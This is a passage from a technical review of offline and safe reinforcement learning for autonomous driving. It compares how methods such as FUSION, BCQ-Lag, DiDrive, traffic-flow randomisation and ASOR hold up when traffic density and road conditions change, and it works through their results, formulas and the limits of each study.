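The cost formula shows part of what happened. Since a collision or a departure ends the episode, the two together can add at most 2 to its cost. Even if every failed BCQ-Lag episode had ended with both, they would account for only 1.22 of the average cost of 6.22. The remaining 5 must come from speeding, compared with at most 0.89 in the first test. The policy was therefore breaking the speed limit far more in the denser traffic. The reward pays for distance and speed, and a crash reduces it only by cutting the drive short and forfeiting the arrival bonus,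 so a fast car that crashes late can still score well. (Longer routes could also raise the reward, but the expert's reward hardly changed.)

Cost can also be a misleading measure of performance. GSA's reward rose and its cost fell, but its success rate dropped from 0.34 to 0.03. Ending an episode early can lower its cost by leaving less time for speeding. Lin and colleagues report that CPQ had the lowest cost in the second test because it lingered near the starting point. BNN had the second-highest success rate of the learned policies in that test, behind FUSION, but also the highest cost of any policy, nearly all of it from speeding.

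Success rates should fall somewhat with more cars on the road. Suppose each encounter with another car is as risky as before and encounters become 1.5 times as frequent. A policy with success rate p should then succeed at a rate of p^1.5. This gives 0.85 for FUSION (actual 0.82), 0.73 for the expert (actual 0.72) and 0.70 for BCQ-Lag (actual 0.39). The calculation is crude because some failures involve no other car, and the expert's results varied widely. But it suggests that FUSION lost about as much as the extra encounters would explain, while BCQ-Lag also got worse at handling each encounter or had trouble with the new road blocks.

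### How FUSION chooses an action

FUSION's policy is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It reads a sequence of recent states and actions along with two running totals: the reward still wanted (reward-to-go) and the cost still allowed (cost-to-go). From the recordings, it learns which actions tend to go with high reward and low cost. At test time the operator sets an initial reward target and cost limit, and after each step the totals become

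R_t = max{R̂, R_{t−1} − r_t} and C_t = min{Ĉ, C_{t−1} − c_t}

where R̂ and Ĉ are the network's own predictions. Suppose that the remaining allowance is 1 and the car exceeds the speed limit by 5 km/h for one step, which costs 0.1. That leaves 0.9, but if the network predicts a future cost of only 0.6, the allowance becomes 0.6. The rule always takes the more demanding of the two numbers. This helps explain how a policy trained on drivers with an average cost of 16 could have a cost of 0.52.

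Two further training tasks shape what the network learns about a scene. The first is the causal world model. It splits the state into components, such as the lidar readings, and treats each as the result of a few earlier variables, its "parents" (PA), plus random noise. The probability of the next part of a drive is then a product:

p(reward-to-go | PA) · p(cost-to-go | PA) · p(action | PA) · Π_i p(next state component i | PA)

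The training loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it penalises the network for poor predictions of the reward, the cost and the next state as well as for poor imitation of the action. Mechanisms such as how the car ahead brakes are learned separately in the hope that they remain valid when other parts of the scene change.

The method doesn't specify which variables are parents. Lin and colleagues infer the connections from the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly each prediction draws on each earlier item. These weights were more concentrated with the world model than without it, with an average entropy of 29.1 against 34.3. However, a concentrated pattern needn't be causal, because a network can also concentrate on a coincidence in the recordings.

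The second task is safety-aware bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action has the same reward, the same cost and the same distribution over next states in both. Since exact matches are rare, FUSION uses a distance:

d(s₁,s₂) = E[ |r₁ − r₂| + λ|c₁ − c₂| + γW₂(p̂₁, p̂₂) ]

E averages over the policy's actions in the two states, λ now sets the weight of the safety term, and W₂ is a Wasserstein distance between the predicted distributions over next states. Each training step takes a batch of recorded states, pairs them at random with a shuffled copy of the batch, and computes d for each pair. It then adjusts the encoder, which turns a state into a list of numbers called its code, so that the two codes in each pair lie about d apart. For example, with γ = 0.95, if the rewards differ by 0.2, the costs are equal and the next-state distributions are 1 apart, the codes should be 0.2 +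 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 apart.

Scenes that lead to much the same outcomes should therefore get similar codes, even if they look different. A crowded scene could then produce the same action as a quieter one if the extra cars make no difference. The codes should still distinguish between scenes that look alike but carry different risks.

In the denser traffic, however, the encoder relies on predictions p̂ learned from sparser traffic. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this part of FUSION needs a good estimate of the transition dynamics, which generally requires varied data with good coverage. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that missing transitions are particularly harmful to offline bisimulation, because errors in the codes carry over into the policy trained on them.

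Another drawback of adding the reward and cost differences into one distance is that two states that differ only in reward can be as far apart as two that differ only in cost. In *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025) instead separate the reward-related and cost-related parts of the state. They argue that safe offline methods fail at test time because the training data contains only some of the endless possible combinations of these parts.

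### What each part contributes

Lin and colleagues also tested FUSION with one part removed or reduced at a time. Each cell again gives the result under policy mismatch, then the result under dynamics mismatch.

| Version | Safety cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full FUSION | 0.52 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| Shorter memory | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| No world model | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.41 → 0.24 |
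| No bisimulation | 3.46 → 5.60 | 0.58 → 0.08 |

Removing bisimulation increased the effect of the shift the most. Without it, the success rate fell by 0.50 between the two tests, compared with 0.08 for the full method.

The short-memory version of FUSION did equally badly in both tests. If FUSION used its memory to recognise heavy traffic, as the car in the counting example did, a short memory should have hurt more in the second test. Memory clearly matters for FUSION's driving in general, but this experiment gives no sign that FUSION uses it to identify the traffic.

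All three reduced versions had lower success rates than BCQ-Lag in both tests. FUSION's advantage thus comes from the combination, not from the causal model or bisimulation alone. The cost limit is also weak, since two of the reduced versions stayed below an average cost of 1 in both tests while failing in more than half of all episodes.

### Separating density from the map

The FUSION tests changed traffic density and road blocks together, so their results can't show how much of BCQ-Lag's loss came from each. The p^1.5 calculation can't separate the two effects either, because it assumes that the roads stayed the same. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) has the same problem. It tested a safety method at three MetaDrive difficulty levels, and the method raised the catastrophe rate by 18.7 percentage points on the easy level and lowered it by 12.2 on the hard one. The harder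 levels have both denser traffic and larger maps, so the paper draws no conclusion about which of them matters.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiDrive*, varied the two separately in another simulator, CARLA. They trained every method on the same recordings from one virtual town, Town03. The recordings contain more than 7,000 trajectories and 1.1 million time steps, from a mixture of expert and random driving. They then tested the policies with 20, 40 and 60 other vehicles in Town03 and in Town05, which was not in the training data. The table gives the success rates for the lightest and heaviest traffic, each from 100 episodes.

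| Method | Town03, 20 vehicles | Town03, 60 vehicles | Town05, 20 vehicles | Town05, 60 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 77% | 33% | 72% | 58% |
| CQL | 86% | 74% | 85% | 70% |
| TD3-BC | 87% | 72% | 81% | 35% |
| Diffusion-QL | 90% | 77% | 82% | 66% |
| DiDrive | 92% | 85% | 89% | 81% |

The results for TD3-BC, which adds a behaviour-cloning term to ordinary reinforcement learning, show why the separation matters. It lost 15 percentage points with more traffic alone, 6 in the new town alone, and 52 with both, which is 31 more than the sum of the separate losses. The standard error of that excess across test episodes is about 8 points, so chance differences between episodes are unlikely to explain it, although another training run might give a different figure. For CQL, Diffusion-QL and DiDrive, the combined loss was within 3 points of the sum. If BCQ-Lag behaves like TD3-BC, there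 may be no sensible way to divide its loss between density and road blocks.

With 60 vehicles, IQL did better in the unseen town than in the familiar one, possibly because one town has more road, which would make the same number of vehicles less dense there. Guo and colleagues give no vehicle count for the training recordings in their description of the set-up, so it is unclear how much the traffic in each test differs from the training traffic.

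DiDrive itself generates actions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It gives more weight to good recorded actions and strengthens the signals that indicate nearby danger, such as a short gap to the car ahead. The weighting did most of the work. Without it, success in Town03 with 60 vehicles fell from 85% to 44%, whereas a version that kept the weighting but dropped both danger-related modules still reached 78%. (The 40-vehicle figures for the full method in this comparison match those given elsewhere for Town05, so they may be a copying error.)

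In CARLA too, a policy could earn a high reward and still fail often. With 60 vehicles, TD3-BC's average reward rose from 540 in Town03 to 2,715 in Town05, while its success rate halved. It had lost most of its reward in Town03 because its speed control was so erratic. The success rate is also easier to inflate than in the FUSION tests, because a car succeeds if it avoids crashing and stays on the road for 1,000 steps, even if it doesn't reach a destination. With 20 vehicles, the success rate of QGPO, another diffusion method, rose from 16% in Town03 to 72% in Town05, but the average distance it drove fell from 125 metres to 55.

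MetaDrive allows a similar separation. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses nine driving tasks that combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic. A researcher could train on the task with easy roads and sparse traffic, then test on the other eight. They could repeat the FUSION experiment in the same way, since Lin, Ding and colleagues' *FUSION* repository contains the code and training data.

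### Other drivers' reactions

Offline methods can also misjudge how other drivers will react, even when the traffic stays the same. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, call this interaction distribution shift. Suppose that in a recording the ego vehicle stays in its lane and a van in the next lane keeps its speed. The training algorithm considers moving in front of the van instead. The recordings contain many such lane changes, so the action looks familiar, but in most of them the driver behind braked. To measure the mismatch, Selim and colleagues use

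Δ = log [ p(τ_a|s,τ_e) / p(τ_a|s,τ̂_e) ]

where τ_a is what the other vehicles did, τ_e is the ego vehicle's recorded path and τ̂_e is the proposed one. If the van keeps its speed half the time when the ego vehicle stays in lane and 5% of the time when it moves over, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. Their method penalises paths for which Δ is too large.

The study tested the method on nuPlan, a benchmark based on real driving logs. In its harder scenarios, when other cars responded to the ego vehicle, behaviour cloning scored 68.2, offline reinforcement learning without the penalty 70.1 and the full method 72.9. When the other cars replayed their recorded paths, all three scored between 78.3 and 78.8, so a test with replayed traffic would have missed the improvement. However, the study did not vary traffic density, and the probabilities in Δ come from the recordings. In denser traffic, drivers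 may have less room to brake or move over, and the penalty would then be based on reactions that no longer apply.

### Using a little data from the new traffic

Much recent work on offline learning under changed dynamics drops the zero-shot requirement. It assumes a large dataset from one set of conditions and a small one from the conditions in which the policy will operate. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the methods into three groups. The first adjusts the training objective, for example by changing the reward of recorded steps that would be unlikely in the new conditions. The second discards such steps, and the third generates additional data that fits the new conditions.

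In traffic, the second approach would remove lane changes from the quiet-road recordings if they worked only because no other driver wanted the gap. That could leave few examples of merging, where the policy most needs them. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) tries to correct the old recordings instead. It uses a model trained on the new conditions to estimate the action and reward that would fit each recorded change of state, and keeps the corrections that are consistent with the new dynamics according to a second model. *MOBODY* (2025) learns a model of the new dynamics and trains the policy in it, so training is not limited to situations where the old and new conditions agree.

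Standard benchmarks reveal little of these methods' value. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, tests for changes in policy rather than in transitions. When the friction changed for a simulated hopping robot, the method's reward dropped significantly if it didn't account for the shift.

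All of these methods need at least some recordings from the new traffic. A developer with a few hours of rush-hour recordings could use these methods to adapt a policy trained on quiet roads, but the policies in the FUSION test had no such data.

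## Randomised driver behaviour in training and rising density in testing

A developer who trains in a simulator has an option that fixed recordings don't offer, which is to change how the other cars drive. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, did this for two tasks, merging onto a main road and overtaking on a two-lane freeway. They then tested the policies in heavier traffic than they had trained in. (Yuan Lin, the first author, is not the Lin who led the FUSION study.)

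Both tasks run in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. On the freeway, the other cars have a default top speed of 8.33 metres per second and the ego vehicle averages about 16, so it overtakes repeatedly. The freeway policy receives ten numbers: the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, and the distance and speed of the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane. The policy chooses an acceleration and whether to switch lanes. The merging policy chooses only an acceleration and observes four cars on the main road. Neither policy has memory or receives the entry rate or the other drivers' settings.

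### How the simulated drivers vary

The default cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also uses for some of its test opponents. At each time step it sets a car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The limits on acceleration and braking are a and b, and δ controls how the acceleration tapers off as the car approaches v₀. The desired gap s* is a minimum gap s₀, plus the distance the car covers in T seconds, plus a margin that grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead.

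On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. Behind another car it settles at the gap that makes the bracket zero. In a queue moving at a steady 5 metres per second, with v₀ = 8.33, δ = 4 and a minimum gap of 2 metres, a driver with T = 0.5 seconds follows at 4.8 metres, one with T = 1 at 7.5 metres and one with T = 1.5 at 10.2 metres. A merging car therefore has more room in front of a driver with a larger T.

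Lane changes follow another SUMO model, SL2015. At each step, the driver calculates how much speed they would gain in the other lane and adds it to a running total. If the other lane is slower, the total is halved. Once the total passes a threshold, the driver can change lanes if there is enough room.

Lin, Xie and Liu varied seven parameters:

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration exponent δ | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
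| Time gap T | 1 s | 0.5 to 1.5 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 1.8 to 3.4 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 to 5.5 m/s² |
| Top speed | 8.33 m/s | 7.33 to 9.33 m/s |
| Eagerness to change lanes for speed | 1 | 0 to 100 |
| Assertiveness when changing lanes | 1 | 1 to 5 |

Every new car gets its driver parameters from normal distributions. Each mean is the middle of the parameter's range and the standard deviation is a sixth of the range's width, so extreme drivers are rare. About two-thirds of drivers keep a time gap between 0.83 and 1.17 seconds. The mean equals the default for the five car-following parameters, but the average eagerness to change lanes is 50, compared with a default of 1. Randomisation therefore changes the average driver as well as making drivers more varied.

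Because each car draws its values separately, the overall mix hardly changes between episodes. With 16 cars, the average time gap varies by only about 0.04 seconds from one episode to the next, so the policy never trains in a town where all the cars follow closely. *Sim2Signal* (2026), which trains traffic-light controllers, is closer to the contextual MDP because it draws a new set of five car-following parameters for each episode.

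### Success rates as more cars enter

For the density test, Lin, Xie and Liu used test traffic from LimSim, a slower but more realistic simulator. In LimSim, each car within 50 metres of the ego vehicle compares many possible paths twice a second and follows the one with the lowest penalty for factors including collision risk and lack of smoothness. The policies had trained only in SUMO's rule-based traffic, at the lowest entry rate in the table for each task. Each success rate is the share of 1,000 episodes that the ego vehicle completed without a collision.

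| Task | Cars entering per second | Default training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.14 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Freeway | 0.18 | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Freeway | 0.20 | 66.5% | 99.9% |
| Merging | 0.56 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Merging | 0.72 | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Merging | 0.89 | 91.9% | 98.2% |

On the freeway, 43% more cars cut the default policy's success rate from 98.9% to 66.5%. The rule of thumb from the FUSION comparison, that k times as many encounters turn a success rate p into p^k, predicts 98.4% at the highest entry rate, so the policy must have handled individual encounters much worse in the denser traffic. In merging, the same rule predicts 93.6% at the highest entry rate, not far above the actual 91.9%. The difference may be because the merging car has to find only one gap, while the freeway car has to find one after another at about twice the speed of the traffic.

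As in the FUSION tests, reward could stay high while failures increased. The default policy's average reward on the freeway rose from 187 to 190 between the first two entry rates, even though its failure rate rose more than fivefold. The average reward fell to 109 only at an entry rate of 0.20 cars per second.

The entry rates are easier to interpret than the densities. Lin, Xie and Liu report a density of about 16 cars per kilometre for merging, with an entry rate of 0.56 cars per second. At the default top speed, that rate should produce about 67 cars per kilometre, so it is unclear how crowded the main road was.

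### Crossing training traffic with test traffic

Lin, Xie and Liu also trained policies in LimSim itself and tested every policy in all three kinds of traffic at the original entry rates. Each cell gives the merging success rate, then the freeway success rate.

| Test traffic | Trained in default traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 98.5%, 100% | 76.4%, 99.7% | 91.6%, 100% |
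| LimSim | 95.2%, 98.9% | 97.5%, 99.6% | 98.2%, 99.9% |
| Randomised | 56.0%, 80.4% | 66.7%, 89.0% | 99.3%, 99.4% |

(The merging result for the default policy in LimSim is 95.2% here and 95.9% in the density test, although the conditions appear to be the same.)

Training in LimSim's realistic traffic took more than three times as long as training with randomised drivers, and the resulting policies still did badly among randomised drivers. In LimSim traffic, the policies trained with randomised drivers scored 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points higher than the LimSim policies, but differences this small could easily be chance. Lin, Xie and Liu conclude that the realistic simulator is better for testing than for training.

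To find out which parameters matter, they retrained the randomised policy with one parameter at a time held at its default:

| Held at default | Merging success, randomised traffic | Merging success, LimSim | Freeway success, randomised traffic | Freeway reward, randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 187 |
| Exponent δ | 99.9% | 95.6% | 97.2% | 170 |
| Time gap | 92.5% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 170 |
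| Maximum acceleration | 97.3% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 181 |
| Maximum braking | 94.2% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 171 |
| Top speed | 65.0% | 93.7% | 89.9% | 97 |
| Lane-change eagerness | – | – | 100% | 132 |
| Assertiveness | – | – | 97.7% | 174 |
| All | 56.0% | 95.2% | 80.4% | 126 |

Top speed stands out because, when it was not varied in training, the merging policy did only slightly better among randomised drivers than a policy trained with no randomisation. The smaller differences are harder to trust, since Lin, Xie and Liu report no repeated training runs.

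### Why driver variety might help with density

The usual argument for domain randomisation doesn't apply to the density result. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives the condition φ_t ∈ Φ, meaning that the test parameters φ_t must lie in the set Φ from which training parameters are drawn. Lin, Xie and Liu never varied the entry rate in training, so a rate of 0.20 cars per second lies outside Φ.

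One possible explanation is that randomised traffic should contain some crowded stretches even when it is sparse, and learning to handle them may prepare the freeway policy for much of what heavier traffic requires. Density affects the policy's input only through the distances and speeds of four neighbours. Cars rarely catch up with one another if every driver wants to travel at 8.33 metres per second, but if top speeds vary, fast cars collect behind slow ones. The top speeds of two random drivers typically differ by about 0.47 metres per second, which changes the distance between them by about 57 metres in the two minutes they take to cover the kilometre. The average spacing at the training density of 11 cars per kilometre is 91 metres.

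This hypothesis is consistent with the importance of top speed in the ablations, but those tests used the original entry rates. Top speeds also varied in the randomised test traffic, so a policy trained without that variation could do badly there for that reason alone. A better experiment would train a policy among identical drivers who enter the road in tight groups. If crowded stretches explain the result, that policy should also cope with 0.20 cars per second.

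Another explanation is that the policy learns wider safety margins from randomisation. It can't observe whether the driver behind brakes hard or gently, so it has to leave room for both, and extra room helps in heavy traffic too. The policy's lower speed on the freeway fits this explanation, though both effects could be at work.

### Density and the change of simulator

The density test also changed the traffic model, because the test cars followed LimSim's rules instead of SUMO's. At 0.14 cars per second, the change of simulator alone lowered the default freeway policy's performance by 1.1 percentage points. But the effect of a new traffic model may grow with density, as the effect of a new town did for TD3-BC in the CARLA tests. The paper doesn't include a test of the default policy in default traffic at 0.20 cars per second, which would help to separate the two effects.

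In a related study from the same university, *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on a similar two-lane road in SUMO, using the same type of learning algorithm, at 15 cars per kilometre. They then changed only the density, keeping the driver models the same. The policy crashed in none of 400 episodes at 10 cars per kilometre, 4 (1%) at 15 and 10 (2.5%) at 18. The rise from 4 crashes to 10 could be partly chance, and is nothing like a collapse to 66.5%. However, the density rose only 20% above the training level, so the study can't rule out a collapse in heavier traffic.

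*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) doubled the traffic density from 20 vehicles in training to 40 in testing. The method that performed best in traffic had a success rate of 0.70 on empty roads, 0.57 with 20 vehicles and 0.33 with 40. If each extra vehicle had reduced the success rate by the same proportion, it would have been about 0.46 with 40 vehicles, so the rate again fell by more than the extra encounters would explain.

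In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the effect of density depended on how strongly an adversary disturbed the policy. No method did noticeably worse in the denser of two test environments when the disturbances were weak, but three standard algorithms did when they were stronger. When the disturbances were stronger still, a fourth method's success rate in the denser traffic fell from around 80% to below 10%. A change of traffic model, though not adversarial, could similarly produce small errors that are harmless until denser traffic leaves less room to correct them.

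### What randomisation costs

On the freeway, the randomised policy drove 3% to 4% more slowly than the default policy at each entry rate in LimSim, a small loss of speed for avoiding a 33.5% failure rate. The loss of performance can be larger elsewhere. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) notes that domain randomisation tends to produce overly conservative policies when the dynamics vary widely. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), policies trained with all the car model's parameters randomised had longer lap times than those trained with only friction randomised. The racing policies had no memory, so they couldn't adapt to the car they were driving. The policies of Lin, Xie and Liu similarly can't adapt to other drivers.

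A safer policy isn't always slower. Xu and colleagues also trained a version with a limit on how often the car came within 2.7 seconds of a collision. At 18 cars per kilometre, this version crashed in 0.75% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary policy, and drove slightly faster.

Caution also doesn't explain the largest loss in performance, which occurred in default merging traffic. The randomised policy succeeded in 91.6% of episodes there, compared with 98.5% for the policy trained in that traffic. Slow driving alone doesn't cause collisions, and the default parameter values are the most common ones in randomised training. But that training never included a road on which every driver had those values at once. When all drivers have the same top speed, a gap that is too short may stay too short, whereas among varied drivers it often opens or closes. If the policy learned to rely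 on such changes, uniform traffic would be unfamiliar to it. This explanation is also untested.

The randomised merging policy also had the lowest average reward of the three policies in LimSim, despite its high success rate. The merging reward includes penalties for jerky driving, for making the car behind brake and for ending up too close to one side of the gap. So the policy avoided collisions but merged less smoothly.

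### Newer work on varied traffic

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) randomises much more than driver behaviour. The number of vehicles varies between scenes and can exceed the number in any of the recordings the maps come from. Some of the other cars follow the IDM in a default, assertive or cautious mode, and can switch mode during an episode. Vehicle dynamics and reward weights also vary, but the policy receives their current values as inputs, so it doesn't have to learn a single compromise behaviour for all of them.

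The resulting policy scored 70.87 out of 100 on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult situations that includes lane changes at low, medium and high density. The best earlier planner scored 63.66. On a larger version of the benchmark, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault but only 67.1 for progress along the route. The low progress score could reflect the conservatism that randomisation can cause, but the benchmark comparison does not include a version of the policy trained without randomised traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) varies both driving styles and densities, but it also compares its method with other algorithms rather than with the same algorithm in uniform traffic.

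More demanding training traffic doesn't always produce a better driving policy. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) trained the same initial policy on different sets of scenes and compared the resulting policies in one test scene. The policy trained on the most intense interactions, at about 10 vehicles per kilometre, accepted a narrow gap and crashed. The one trained on the smoothest traffic, at about 7 vehicles per kilometre, slowed early and got through. The scene sets also differed in speed, acceleration and following distance, and the paper doesn't attribute the outcome to any one of these differences.

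### Hand-written rules in dense traffic

Even a driving policy that isn't learned can be suited to one kind of traffic. MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes") is a widely used lane-changing rule. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes it as first checking that the cars ahead and behind in the other lane are far enough away, then weighing the benefit of moving. In dense traffic, the first check may almost never pass.

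Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, tested a MOBIL-based rule in a simulated traffic jam. A stopped vehicle blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle has 40 seconds to merge into the next lane, where the gaps are 1 to 6 metres long. Bouton and colleagues tuned the rule's parameters, but it still performed badly, which they attribute to MOBIL being designed for sparse traffic. Their learned merging policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, with fewer collisions and time-outs than the rule. They set no minimum gap for lane changes, because large gaps are so rare in dense traffic that the car would never merge. The learned policies still collided in more than 2% of runs.

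Newer comparisons also favour learned policies. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), every learned highway policy outperformed a conservative combination of IDM and MOBIL in all traffic conditions, including densities above those in training. On InterPlan, Wu and colleagues list a score of 31 for IDM with MOBIL, the same as for IDM alone.

More elaborate planners can also perform worse in dense traffic. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested two methods built on model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out its first part. Both merged onto a highway flawlessly in low to moderate traffic, but at the hardest level their success rates fell to between 83.3% and 87.8%.

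Bouton and colleagues varied both the other drivers' behaviour and the number of cars in training, from 10 to 50, and ran all their tests with 50 cars. Their learned policies' training had therefore included the test density, which gave them a clear advantage over the policies that Lin, Xie and Liu tested.

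## Learning from several traffic densities at once

A drawback of training at several densities, as Bouton and colleagues did, is that the right driving at one density can be wrong at another. Xue and colleagues presented a method for this problem, ASOR (Accessible State Oriented Regularization), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

ASOR builds on a kind of imitation learning that copies the states an expert passes through and ignores the expert's actions. This assumes that a good driver reaches much the same states under any dynamics, even if the actions needed to reach them may differ. For example, the driver of a heavier car presses the pedal harder to reach the same speed. The assumption fails when traffic density changes. In the junction example from Xue and colleagues, a learner that copies the high-speed states of an expert in light traffic is likely to crash in dense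 traffic.

### States that only some traffic allows

The state visitation distribution measures how much of its time a policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ)·Σ_t γ^t·P(s_t = s)

Earlier time steps get more weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In the invented example of fast and slow driving, a car that always drives fast spends 98% of this discounted time on the road in light traffic and 84% in heavy traffic, and the rest in the crashed state.

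A state is globally accessible if, in every training context, at least one policy has some chance of reaching it. In the lava grid from earlier, for example, the last entry in the state is 1 if lava lies within one step and 0 if not. One block of lava stays in row 1, and another appears in row 2, 3, 4 or 5. The reward is -0.02 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode.

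For a cell in row 3, in a column that the movable lava covers, the last entry in the state is 1 when the lava is in row 4 and 0 when it is in row 5. Neither version of the state occurs in every grid, so neither is globally accessible.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly when the movable lava was in row 5. It treated two cells in that row as good places, presumably because they were safe in the other grids. Adding ASOR greatly raised PPO's average reward.

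The definition depends only on whether a state can be reached, not on whether it is safe, so in traffic it excludes fewer states than the driving example suggests. Even on a crowded road, a gap may open for a few seconds and let a car reach high speed. However, ASOR's practical algorithm estimates how often policies visit each state instead of applying the strict definition.

### How ASOR changes the reward

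ASOR is an addition to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. In the driving experiment that algorithm is ESCP, which already has a context encoder, a network that summarises recent experience. Training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm picks one of the training contexts, such as a traffic density.
2. At each time step, the encoder turns the current state, the last action and its own previous output into a short list of numbers z, the context code. The policy chooses an action from the state and z.
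3. The algorithm stores the results with earlier experience and draws a batch from the whole store.
4. It puts the states that have both a high estimated value and a high visit frequency into a set P, and the other states into a set Q.
5. It trains a discriminator D, a network that learns to distinguish states in P from states in Q.
6. It adds λ·log D(s) to the reward of each step in the batch, where λ is a weight, and uses the new rewards to update the encoder, the policy and the value estimates.

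Counting visits directly doesn't work when speeds and distances are continuous, because a car almost never returns to exactly the same state. In its smaller environments, ASOR instead trains several models to predict the next state and compares their predictions. Strong disagreement suggests the state is rare in the training data.

The discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1. If a kind of state is four times as common in P as in Q, the best possible output is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The logarithm of the output is negative, so the added term is always a penalty, and it is smallest for states typical of P.

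The visit estimates pool all training contexts, which can hide the problem ASOR is meant to solve. Suppose half the training data comes from light traffic and half from dense traffic. A state that takes up 20% of the time in light traffic and never occurs in dense traffic has an overall share of 10%. A state that takes up 5% of the time at both densities has an overall share of 5%, so it ranks lower even though it is the globally accessible one.

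### Keeping states that are unsafe elsewhere

A policy for both densities should still drive fast where that is safe. ASOR allows this in principle because it keeps the original reward and gives the policy the context code. However, the discriminator receives only the state, so it penalizes a given state equally at every density.

The invented example shows how much the weight λ matters. Suppose the state also includes the car's speed, and D is 0.8 for slow driving and 0.2 for fast driving. With λ = 0.3, each second of fast driving is penalized by 0.3·ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.42 more than a second of slow driving. This exceeds the 0.4 gained by driving fast, so even a policy whose input shows that the traffic is light will drive slowly and earn 12 instead of 17.6.

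With λ = 0.1, the extra penalty is only 0.14, which leaves fast driving with an advantage of 0.26 per second. That exceeds the average crash loss in light traffic (about 0.11) but not in heavy traffic (1.12), so the policy can choose to drive fast in light traffic and slower in heavy traffic.

The reverse problem can occur in a traffic jam, where the car may have to merge into a gap of a few metres. Cars don't need to drive this close together on a quiet road, so states with such small gaps may be rare in the combined data and receive a large penalty. Giving the discriminator the context code would allow a different penalty at each density, but training at each density would then benefit less from experience at the others.

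### The performance bound

Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on performance. In words, suppose that a policy visits nearly the same states in every context as an expert visits in one of them, counting only the expert's globally accessible states. The policy then earns nearly as much as the best policy in any context. In symbols, with ω for the context as before,

η(π) ≥ max_ω η(π*_ω) − (2R_s + 6L + 2R_max·ε)/(1 − γ)

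Here η is the expected discounted reward, π*_ω is the best policy for context ω, and R_max is the largest reward. ε is an upper bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the distributions of states that the policy and the expert visit. L limits how strongly the reward depends on the action when the current and next states are held fixed, and is 0 in MetaDrive.

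R_s comes from the assumption that if one step can lead from s to s' in one context, some route of at most M steps leads from s to s' in every other context. R_s is an upper limit on the reward lost by taking this detour. Xue and colleagues give M = 3 and R_s = 0.03 for the lava grid. They note that the bound becomes weak if R_s is large, for example if one cell had a reward of −100.

The error term is linear in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 5, compared with about 26 for the simulation lemma's quadratic error. But the simulation lemma uses the difference in a single step, while ε measures the difference in visits over whole drives, after the single-step differences have accumulated. In the invented example, heavy traffic raises the crash probability by 0.009 per second but changes the fast car's visitation distribution by 0.14, about 16 times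 as much. So ε already includes much of the simulation lemma's extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here.

A more serious problem for traffic is that the proof assumes the present state and action completely determine the next state, although the theorem's definitions allow random transitions. With random traffic, the bound can fail. If the state in the invented example includes speed and the reward depends only on the next state, then L = 0. Every step possible in light traffic, including a crash, is also possible in heavy traffic, so R_s = 0. A car that always drives slowly visits exactly the states that the heavy-traffic expert visits, whatever the density, so ε = 0. The bound then implies that slow driving earns at least 17.6, the best value in light traffic, but it earns 12.

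The assumption about detours also rules out the situation that motivated ASOR. If every context can reproduce every step of the others, and drives begin in the same states, then any state reachable in one context is reachable in all of them, so there are no inaccessible states to exclude. The main evidence for ASOR is therefore its experiments.

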